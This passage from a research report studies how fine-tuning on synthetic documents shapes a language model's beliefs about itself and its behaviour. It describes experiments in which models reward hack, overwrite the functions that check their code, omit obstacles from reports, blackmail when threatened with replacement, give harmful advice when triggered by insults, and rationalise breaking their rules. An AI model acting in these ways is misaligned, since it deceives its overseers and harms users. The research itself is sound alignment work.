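| Falsehood | Claim itself, 3B | Related claims, 3B | Claim itself, 8B | Related claims, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics varies by location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Training always raised the smaller model's credence in related claims, but also shifted its credence in unrelated ones. The larger model's credence in unrelated claims mostly held steady, and its credence in related claims rose for only one of the three falsehoods. The dwarf planet is a weak test because both models gave it high credence from the start (0.94 and 0.85). Two models and three falsehoods are too few to establish a trend with model size. Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model used implanted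 facts in distantly related estimates, so larger models can do this.

Training also made the model distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between its average probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so unusual text may be enough to cause the damage even if everything in it is true.

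When the facts taught to a model about itself are true, the developer can also check whether the model draws correct conclusions from them. If Astra Next learns that it miscounts lists, it may come to expect that it also miscounts the words in an essay, and the developer can test whether it actually miscounts them. Its confidence in its French should not change. If that confidence falls too, the model has learned a general self-doubt that could make it refuse or hedge on tasks it does well.

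### Documents, chats and framings

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the form of the training text affects what a model learns about itself. They wrote documents about Claude's intended character in several styles. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others what Claude empirically tends to be like, and others what Claude prefers to do. Claude then turned each set of documents into chats by writing user questions and using lightly reworded versions of the documents as the answers. The researchers trained separate models on the documents and on the chats, and scored them on factual recall, hallucination and open questions.

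Documents did better than chats on recall and hallucination, whichever framing was used. They did only slightly better on open questions, which depend more on how a model behaves in conversation. The researchers do not single out a best framing.

Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and mainly learns how to use that knowledge from chats. Training on a chat that contains new information could teach the model that the information is true, or that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about this subject.

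Slocum and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for chats, but chats worked as well as documents when the training loss covered the user's side as well as the assistant's. It is not obvious why this change would stop a model from making things up, so the explanation may be incomplete. Synthetic chats also produced strong belief in GPT-4.1, which the researchers could not train on plain documents. Documents are the safer choice, but a developer whose fine-tuning interface accepts only chats can still teach facts.

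Developers can probably also be open about where the documents come from. Slocum and colleagues labeled every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief only in egregiously false claims. A truthful notice that a language model wrote the document from the developer's fact sheet should weaken belief even less.

Kutasov and colleagues' scores do not measure whether the models distinguished what Anthropic wants Claude to do from what Claude does. To test this, a developer should ask the model both "What does Anthropic want Claude to do when it is unsure of a count?" and "How often does Claude do this?" If the model has read only about the aim and answers "always" to the second question, it has mistaken the aim for a description of Claude's behavior.

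In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models with better recall also tended to answer open questions better and resort to blackmail less in a test scenario. This suggests that the models did more than memorise the text. But some models had trained on many more tokens than others, which could have improved all three scores separately. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning raised recall without improving answers to the open questions.

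### "Claude" and "you"

These models answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character. Adding good example answers about Claude's values to chat fine-tuning did not remove the gap. It also remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained with these methods.

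A model can use most implanted facts, such as those about gravity or baking, without knowing who is speaking. But a fact about the model is useful only if the model recognises that it is the one described. Otherwise, Astra Next could explain correctly that Astra Next miscounts long lists, then count a long list itself and report the result with full confidence. A developer who tested only the explanation would conclude that the documents had worked. In real tasks, users rarely mention the model's name, and often do not say "you" either.

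A gap between the model's answers about "Astra Next" and its answers about "you" has at least two possible causes, and they need different remedies. The model may not connect the name with itself, or it may know its own name but describe itself more favourably than it would describe anyone else, a shift that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

The developer can tell the causes apart by asking about both neutral facts, such as the name of the model's predecessor, and faults, using both forms of the question. A bias toward flattering answers should not affect neutral facts, so if the gap appears for those too, the model has probably not connected the documents with itself. If the gap appears only for faults, the bias is the more likely cause, and more documents about lineage would not help.

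Another version of the test gives the model a different name. A shop might use Astra Next as an assistant called Mia, with a system prompt that never mentions Astra Next. The persona can change the assistant's tone, but the model has the same weights and makes the same counting errors, so Mia should check a long list as carefully as Astra Next would under its own name.

### A minimal test set

The developer should choose a few entries from the fact sheet, including a neutral fact, a strength and a fault, and ask the model the same questions about them before and after training. None of the questions should appear in the documents or in later training, because training on what a test measures can make the test less trustworthy. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used reinforcement learning to stop models from citing the prompt as their source, and then found it harder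 to trust tests that counted such citations.

Belief tests also cannot show that an entry in the fact sheet is correct. If the sheet gave the wrong error rate for counting, a model that had learned it well would still pass every test, so the developer has to measure the counting errors separately.

| Test | Example | What a failure probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by name | "How often does Astra Next miscount long lists?" | The model has not learned the fact; the documents may be too few, vague or inconsistent |
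| Recall as "you" | "How often do you miscount long lists?" | If neutral facts fail too, the model has not connected the name with itself; if only faults fail, it is flattering itself |
| Unprompted use | Split a bill among 140 listed guests | The fact has low salience in tasks |
| Indirect estimate | How many of 200 stock reports will need correcting? | The model has learned the wording but cannot reason from it |
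| Challenge | Two objections, from users who overrate and underrate it | The belief is shallow, or the model agrees with whatever users say |
| Neighbouring beliefs | Essay word counts, and the quality of its French | No change where tests show a related fault: the fact is isolated; a change in unrelated beliefs: general self-doubt |
| Limits of the fact | Count five names | The model has learned a broader fault than the one in the documents |
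| Truth probe | "I often miscount long lists" | The model may be going along with the claim, or the probe may be reacting to the style of the documents |

The questions take little compute, so they can be repeated throughout training. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* recommends testing at several checkpoints to see whether learning has levelled off. If recall by name has stopped improving but the model still fails the bill-splitting test, more documents of the same kind are unlikely to help.

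## How descriptions of a model change what it does

Training a model on documents that describe one of its faults may make it show that fault more often. Next-word prediction does not separate learning that an assistant cheats from learning to predict what a cheating assistant would write, and the model uses the same predictions when it writes as the assistant. Likewise, documents that describe a model as honest could make it more honest.

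Researchers have studied this effect using invented claims about Claude, stories about fictional characters, and documents about how a developer wants a model to behave. None of these is a true account of a model's own faults, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to training on such accounts.

### Claims that Claude cheats

In an early experiment, published in January 2025 as preliminary work, Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write documents about two fictional worlds. In one, Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, Anthropic's training tasks are easy to exploit, and exploiting them is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never reward hacks, the tasks are secure, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. Both sets used words about AI and reward hacking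 about equally often, so any difference between models trained on them should come from the claims rather than the topic.

The researchers trained pretrained models of several sizes on one set or the other, with three passes over the documents. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one, a model had to write a persuasive phone review from the phone's specifications, and could exaggerate the features and play down reported problems. The prompt included a few examples of honest work and a statement that nobody overseeing the model would see its scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering. Another model judged the answers and the reasoning.

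| Model and measure | No documents | "Claude always reward hacks" | "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku base model, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku base model, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents shifted behaviour in the direction they described, but by much less than they described. A model trained on documents saying that Claude always cheats cheated in 9.1 percent of cases. However, one large model did not cheat more after training on the unfavourable documents, which the researchers could not explain, and a small one did not cheat less after training on the favourable ones, probably because it often failed to stay on task. Some of the judging criteria were also loose. One was whether an answer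 used pretentious language, which an honest model might also do, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates.

After training on the favourable documents, which described a Claude that never cheats, the largest model's rate of reasoning about reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents that present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. The model learned the recommended conduct, but it also learned to think about reward. Training a model on a document that says to report obstacles because graders like complete reports could have the same effect.

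The researchers then gave the Haiku models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. After this, the unfavourable documents also increased deception and made the model more likely to match its answers to a user's stated politics. In a coding test, the model could cheat by overwriting the function that checked its code. It tried this in 0.09 percent of cases after the unfavourable documents, 0.02 percent without documents, and 0.01 percent after the favourable ones. Only the model trained on the unfavourable documents succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

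More realistic training removed most of the harm. Overwriting fell to about zero after either fine-tuning on example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, harmless and honest answers. The extra deception also disappeared, except that one version of the reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Slightly more reward hacking remained under every scheme, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the favourable documents survived reinforcement learning but not fine-tuning on conversations. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which may preserve more of what it learned before.

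A further experiment suggests that some of the effect can stay hidden. After chat fine-tuning, all of the models reasoned about reward only rarely. The researchers then trained them on tasks that rewarded both cheating and honest solutions. Every model cheated more, but those that had been trained on the unfavourable documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. A good result right after chat fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a document has done no harm.

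These documents were harsher than a truthful record would be, because they presented cheating as constant and sensible. Most of the change came within about 59 million tokens of such text, all at the end of pretraining. A report that a model cheated in 5 percent of tests, with an explanation of why this was wrong, would probably do less damage.

### Text about other AIs

Training text can affect a model without naming it. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that was about 1 percent synthetic. They began with 2,671 test questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For each question, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the misaligned action, and about as many in which it chose the aligned one. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They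 generated no matching documents for a separate set of 1,503 questions based on a textbook.

On the questions with matching documents, the rate of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent after training on text about misaligned AIs, and fell to 9 percent after training on text about aligned ones. Only the effect of the aligned text generalised to the textbook questions, where it lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent. The rate stayed at 40 percent with the misaligned text.

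This is the opposite of the reward hacking experiment, where the unfavourable documents had the larger effect. Part of the reason may be that the starting rate of 4.7 percent had little room to fall. Another possible reason is that the web already contains so many stories about dangerous AIs that adding more has little effect.

The benefit persisted through chat fine-tuning and further training on preferred answers. With a system prompt asking it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the aligned documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained without synthetic documents. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better than the model without synthetic documents. Without that system prompt, adding 500 million synthetic tokens in a short stage at the very end led to bad choices 15.2 percent of the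 time, close to the 13.2 percent from spreading about eleven times as much text throughout training. The aligned documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

OpenAI then tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training that might have masked the effect.

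On the questions from the original study, the three models scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, including some adapted from real ChatGPT traffic to provoke deception, the two models trained on extra documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained without them. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

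OpenAI suggests that training on text about either kind of misalignment makes the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good conduct later. The models might also have become better at recognising tests. Either way, training on 340 million tokens about misbehaving AIs caused no clear lasting harm. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants to write about a model's faults, but those documents described fictional AIs, and a model may respond differently to a description of itself.

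### Documents about the model's own character

Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, which Kutasov and colleagues attributed to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When a model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, they concluded, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from pretraining, including from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a test scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

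Training a model on both documents discussing Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate also kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

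To see whether the improvement would last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of which had been trained on the documents. The advantage persisted, and the combined effect of the documents and the reinforcement learning was larger than either alone would have suggested. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that.

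Training a model on documents about itself can change what it learns from later training. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that linked its taste in cheese to affordability, and another on documents that linked the same taste to American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured American positions in politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

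The method was then tested on a safety problem, in which a company's email agent learns that another system may replace it and could do harm to prevent this. The documents discussed why fear of replacement leads to poor judgement, and the conversations showed suitable answers to simple questions.

| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | Documents and conversations |
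|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both documents and conversations worked far better than training on either alone. On Qwen3-32B, however, training on written reasoning matched the combined result when there were enough conversations, so documents may add less when a developer has plenty of good examples.

The content of the documents mattered too. Some models that had learned bare rules twisted them to justify harmful acts. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this from 20 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, while giving more detailed rules instead reduced it only to 12 percent. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with conversations. Examples of Claude resisting temptation lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent, but examples in which Claude also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent.

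Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini 3 Flash had more mixed results. The team tested whether the model would endorse a simulated therapy client's delusions, break constraints to reach a target, act harmfully when threatened with replacement, or give up its intended traits when another AI pressured it over five turns. Training on conversations that showed these traits improved the results on all four tests. Training on documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from conversations.

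The team also explains why one-sided documents make a model overdo a behaviour. If every document follows the pattern "if X then Y" and X is always true, the model can reduce its loss by learning "always Y".

Training on documents had lasting benefits at Anthropic and almost none at OpenAI. It is hard to say exactly why, because the two companies used different models and tests. But Anthropic's documents described Claude itself, and its later training rewarded the character they described, whereas OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs, and its later training was on mathematics and code. The most likely explanation is that documents mainly influence what a model learns from later training, and do little when that training is unrelated to them.

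### Endorsing a rule without following it

Later training can also contradict the documents. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where AI clerks choose crews for trading voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and fairness with no mention of cost, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

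When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples (2 percent) so that the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In chat, its answers still described the charter's clauses correctly and expressed a preference for following rules over making profits about as often as the first model's answers did.

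The model was less easily swayed than the 2 percent figure suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives and only the 164 contained any evidence about which to act on. Still, the result shows that a few direct examples can outweigh a very large amount of description. Ordinary training could easily supply such examples, for instance if a grader gives a higher score to a tidy report that omits a problem. Training in the opposite direction was also fragile. After the model was trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, making 2 percent of the examples contrary cut profit-seeking choices from 92 to 46 percent.

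Documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. Training on documents about the charter raised adherence to those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses in general terms, without worked examples of clerks applying them.

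Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In another Gemma model, documents increased charter-following by 34 percent after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning. When the model reasoned step by step, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple, fictional setting, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the results are a strong reason not to treat a model's stated commitment to honest reporting as evidence that it reports honestly.

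### When training rewards the fault

Khursheed and colleagues tested a harder case, in which later training rewards breaking the rules. They taught GPT-OSS-20B their five-rule constitution through documents, conversations and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

Without the constitution, the share of such requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. With it, the share was 60 percent after 60 steps, but the two shares were about equal after 120. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts limited the share to 65 percent. The rule against harm may not have caused even the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule changed about as slowly.

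The trained models retained their rules but reasoned, before 92 percent of their harmful answers, that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". Learning the rules made this kind of reasoning more common. The original model argued this way before only 34 percent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

A similar experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and models with the constitution learned to cheat there too. But on text tasks unlike the coding ones, they cheated about half as often as the original model. The training on harmful requests made the original model lie more under pressure, but it barely increased lying in the models with the constitution. Documents may therefore limit how far a fault spreads even when they don't prevent it.

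The reasons behind the rules made little difference in these experiments, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results. One constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and a third derived them from American interests. The third told the model to avoid harm, for example, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Models trained on each constitution broke the rules about equally when rewarded for doing so. A more natural reason might have worked better, but it isn't safe to assume that explaining a rule will stop a model from breaking it for a reward.

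Some explanations may even do harm. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. A known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the prompt during training says that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but doesn't become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined whether documents could deliver the same message in advance.

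Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The training worked by the usual tests of belief: the model spoke well of reward hacking, held its position in debates, and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were incorrect, so it could pass them only by cheating.

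The models with the documents became more misaligned than those without. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting did prevent the wider misalignment when used without the documents. The documents also sped up the cheating and, before any reinforcement learning, made the model somewhat more willing to use blackmail on one test.

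Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had learned in pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that more text about reward hacking strengthened this link even though it was approving. New links were easier to teach. After training on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also began to reason this way about ethical questions. These experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific corpus might have worked. Still, a developer who describes a past fault as harmless or useful could get a model that agrees in conversation but behaves worse after further training.

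### Characters that resemble the assistant

Documents about past failures usually describe an earlier model in the same family, a helpful, polite assistant much like the one in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some reason for concern about this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of them, or 1.7 percent, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted.

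After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users. The test conversations covered subjects absent from the stories, such as medicine and finance, so the model had learned both a general habit and the condition that triggers it. A developer who tested only ordinary, friendly conversations would have missed the fault.

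In another experiment, the assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. Each group had a different odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The assistant took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of cases and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more.

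The narration in a story also affected the model's choices. The researchers wrote stories in which a character gives good advice about spreadsheets while the description of the character's hands and face suggests pleasure or reluctance. When the model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet with a probability of 66 percent after the stories suggesting pleasure, 43 percent after neutral stories, and 16 percent after those suggesting reluctance. A document that portrays a model as anxious about its errors, or as indifferent to them, could pass on that attitude without stating it.

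These findings all concern human characters with invented habits. The main experiments presented the stories as answers to a user's request, but a base model trained directly on the text gave largely similar results. It is unknown whether a dry test report has the same effect as a story, but the report is probably safer because it contains less of the dialogue and detail that a model could imitate.

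Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic take a stricter approach. They instruct the model that writes their documents never to quote Claude behaving badly, because models "could learn that this is how they behave". They report no experiment that isolates the effect of this precaution. A developer whose documents have to include past failures could describe what happened without inventing quotations or transcripts of bad conduct.

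### Writing about past failures

The experiments give fairly direct evidence that descriptions can change a model's behaviour in either direction, that good examples sometimes generalise better than bad ones, and that later training can strengthen or cancel the effect. None of the experiments compared different ways of describing a fault the model really has, so advice on how to describe one is inference.

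The best approach is probably to state the fault, its cause and the right conduct in the same document. If they are in separate documents, some of the training text will show only the fault. The aligned documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so describing a temptation does not necessarily teach it. For the fictional Astra Next and its real predecessor, a passage might read:

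> OpenAI wants Astra Next to name every obstacle in its reports, because a user who does not know a file was missing may rely on an incomplete result.

The cause is unknown here, and the passage states this and doesn't include a made-up one. It can still explain why the right conduct matters, in terms of the user's interests. The explanation doesn't mention scores or rewards, which avoids the side effect of the favourable documents about Claude. The passage also leaves out any sentence that would excuse the omissions, such as "these omissions helped OpenAI improve its tests".

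The developer should also add example conversations to later training that show the right behavior, because documents worked best when combined with them. Looking for training tasks that reward the fault is at least as important. If graders prefer reports that mention no obstacles, the passage above is unlikely to outweigh that reward.

None of this guarantees a good result, so the developer has to measure how often the fault occurs before and after training on the documents. The most informative comparison uses three copies of the model: one trained without documents about the fault, one with documents that only report it, and one with documents that also explain its cause and how the model should behave instead. If the fault becomes more common in the second copy but not the third, the added material is preventing the increase. Each copy should complete real tasks, including ones likely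 to provoke the fault, because a model's behavior can change while its answers in chat stay the same. The developer should run the tests after training on the documents, again after chat fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning. If the fault's rate changes, documents that quote the old rate may no longer be accurate.

Small changes need many trials to detect. If the fault occurs at rate $p_1$ before and $p_2$ after, the number of independent trials needed for each version is roughly

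$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. A rise from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, as in Hu and colleagues' largest model, takes about 520 trials per version. The fall from 4.7 to 3.5 percent takes about 4,300, and the rise in attempts to overwrite the test function, from 0.02 to 0.09 percent, about 17,600. For rare and serious faults, a developer will usually need tests that provoke the behaviour more often than normal use does. If the fault becomes more common and rewriting the documents doesn't help, the developer can remove that entry from the training text and put the fact in the system prompt instead.

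## Keeping the self-description calibrated and current

Training a model on a document that quotes its failure rate can change that rate, and any later training can change it again. Developers therefore have to check how well the model's description of itself matches its behaviour, and update the description when it no longer does. The best evidence on this comes from training models on accurate records of their own behaviour. But the researchers presented those records as questions and answers rather than documents, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

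### Measuring the gap

Calibration is agreement between the rates or confidence a model states and what tests then find. For rates, Blandfort and Pawar report the mean absolute error alongside the signed bias. With $\hat{y}_i$ and $y_i$ again standing for the stated and measured rates in situation $i$, and $C$ for the number of situations, these are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

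Suppose the fictional Astra Next states that it leaves obstacles out of 5 percent of coding reports, 10 percent of research reports and 30 percent of reports on day-long tasks. The rates measured in tests are 15, 12 and 24 percent. The errors are −10, −2 and +6 points, so the mean absolute error is 6 points and the bias is −2. The bias alone would make the model look nearly accurate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The correlation would also look good, at 0.91, because it doesn't measure how far apart the stated and measured rates are. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models given only a description of the situation had an average bias of −19 points, and −42 on the forbidden-tool test.

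Confidence in a single answer needs another measure, because one answer is either right or wrong and has no rate. The usual choice is the Brier score, which *RL-ARC* (2026) defines as the mean squared error between stated confidence and correctness. If the model gives $N$ answers with confidence $q_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(q_j - c_j)^2$$

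Lower scores are better. A model that claims 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If it is right 70 percent of the time, it averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Claiming 70 percent every time would lower the average to 0.21. In general, a model that is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $q$ can expect a score of

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the first term, which is zero only when $q = p$. The second term depends on how often the model is right, so a developer should compare Brier scores only when they come from the same questions, and should check accuracy too.

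### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether fine-tuning could teach models about their own behaviour. They used yes-or-no questions from 151 categories that Anthropic had generated with a language model, none of which overlapped with their nine evaluations. For each category, they measured what they call the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Models agree with statements at similar rates overall, but their gaps barely correlate across models, so a model can't predict its own gap by describing AI assistants in general.

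Three sets of training data came from each model's measured behaviour. The rate records contained some example questions followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?", and the correct reply was a bare number, such as 83. In the difference records, the model had to say how many more or fewer times than a typical model it would answer "yes", with replies such as −17. In the single-answer records, which numbered about 30,000, the model had to predict a property of its next response to one prompt, such as the second word.

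The table shows results for the rate records on 40 categories held out of training. The first three columns of figures are correlations with the acquiescence gap. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.98.

| Model | Before training, own behaviour | After training, new behaviour | After training, old behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
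| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own behaviour much better, but the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's predictions afterwards fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so its self-description was partly out of date. Llama's case is unclear, because Blandfort and Pawar give it as their example of this problem, but in their table its predictions fit its new behaviour better. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and one round of training was almost enough.

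The improvement was mostly confined to the kind of question in the training data. After training on rate records, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose from 0.00 to +0.41 on demographic bias, but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 on sycophancy and from +0.23 to +0.20 on exam accuracy. Some of the gain on demographic bias did not come from self-knowledge. Fine-tuning had made Gemma behave more like other models, so the average behaviour of those models also predicted its behaviour better, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma and between about 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three.

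The single-answer records had an even narrower effect. They raised Llama's accuracy in predicting its own responses from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, while the average correlation for its self-reported rates went from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about how it will respond, so training only has to connect this information to a report. They suggest that no single computation contains a rate across many situations, so training can only link a type of question to a number.

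If this is right, documents will probably teach a model the rates they state and little about any others. They might still work better than these records, because varied documents teach a model to reason from a fact, which a bare number does not. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same facts. Documents could well cause the same change in behaviour, since descriptions of a model can shift what it does.

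### A moving target

Suppose a document states that a model has a failure rate of $s$, and a model trained on the document then fails at rate $f(s)$. The document is accurate only if

$$s = f(s)$$

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Their experiment covered a single round of training, so a worked example has to use invented numbers.

Suppose that a model whose documents say it omits obstacles in a fraction $s$ of its reports actually omits them in a fraction $f(s) = 0.03 + 0.25s$ after training. If the documents claimed that it never omits obstacles, it would omit them in 3 percent of reports, and each percentage point added to the stated rate would add a quarter of a point to the real one. Before writing any documents, the developer measures a rate of 12 percent. The documents state this rate and also explain the right conduct, so the trained model omits obstacles less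 often than they claim, in 6 percent of reports. The developer then corrects the stated rate and trains again.

| Round | Rate in the documents | Rate measured after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 4.0% |

Every round starts from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) rather than from the previous round's model. Otherwise the effects of each round's documents would accumulate, and $f$ would differ from round to round.

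For any straight line $f(s) = a + bs$ with $b \neq 1$, the accurate rate is $s^* = a/(1-b)$, which here is 0.03/0.75, or 4 percent. If $s_0$ is the first rate in the documents and $s_t$ is the rate after $t$ corrections, then

$$s_t - s^* = b^t\,(s_0 - s^*)$$

The rounds converge if $b$ lies between −1 and 1. In the example, each round removes three quarters of the remaining error. If $b$ is negative, perhaps because a model that has read about its frequent failures becomes more careful, the stated rate alternates between too high and too low. If $b$ is greater than 1, each correction moves the stated rate further from the accurate one. If $f$ is a curve, the rounds will converge if the absolute value of its slope stays below some fixed number less than 1.

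*Performative Prediction* (2020) derives conditions of this kind for systems whose predictions influence what they predict. For example, a traffic forecast can jam the road it recommends by sending drivers there. The mathematics carries over to self-description, but no one has measured $f$ for a language model, so we don't know whether real slopes are small.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if $f$ is close to a straight line, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable point, even when further rounds would diverge. In the example, the measured rate fell by 6 points and then by 1.5, so $b$ = 1.5/6 = 0.25. Then $a$ = 6 − 0.25 × 12 = 3 percentage points, which gives $s^*$ = 4 percent.

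Hardt also describes penalising large predictions to force convergence when the feedback is strong. This would be a mistake for a model's account of its faults, because the stated rate would settle too low. If the developer halved every measured rate before putting it into the documents, the example would settle at a stated rate of 1.7 percent and a real rate of 3.4 percent. Averaging the previous stated rate with the new measurement is safer because it dampens overshooting and still settles on the accurate rate.

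Measurement error limits how many rounds are worth running. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 4.5 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is more than the half point left to correct. If a fact sheet includes many rates, a statement about one fault may also affect the rate of another, and two rounds would then no longer be enough to calculate every rate.

New documents for one entry would cost about \$20, at 5 million tokens per entry and \$4 per million tokens. The rest of the update costs more, because the developer has to train the model on the documents, repeat chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning if the documents belong to midtraining, and measure every affected behaviour again.

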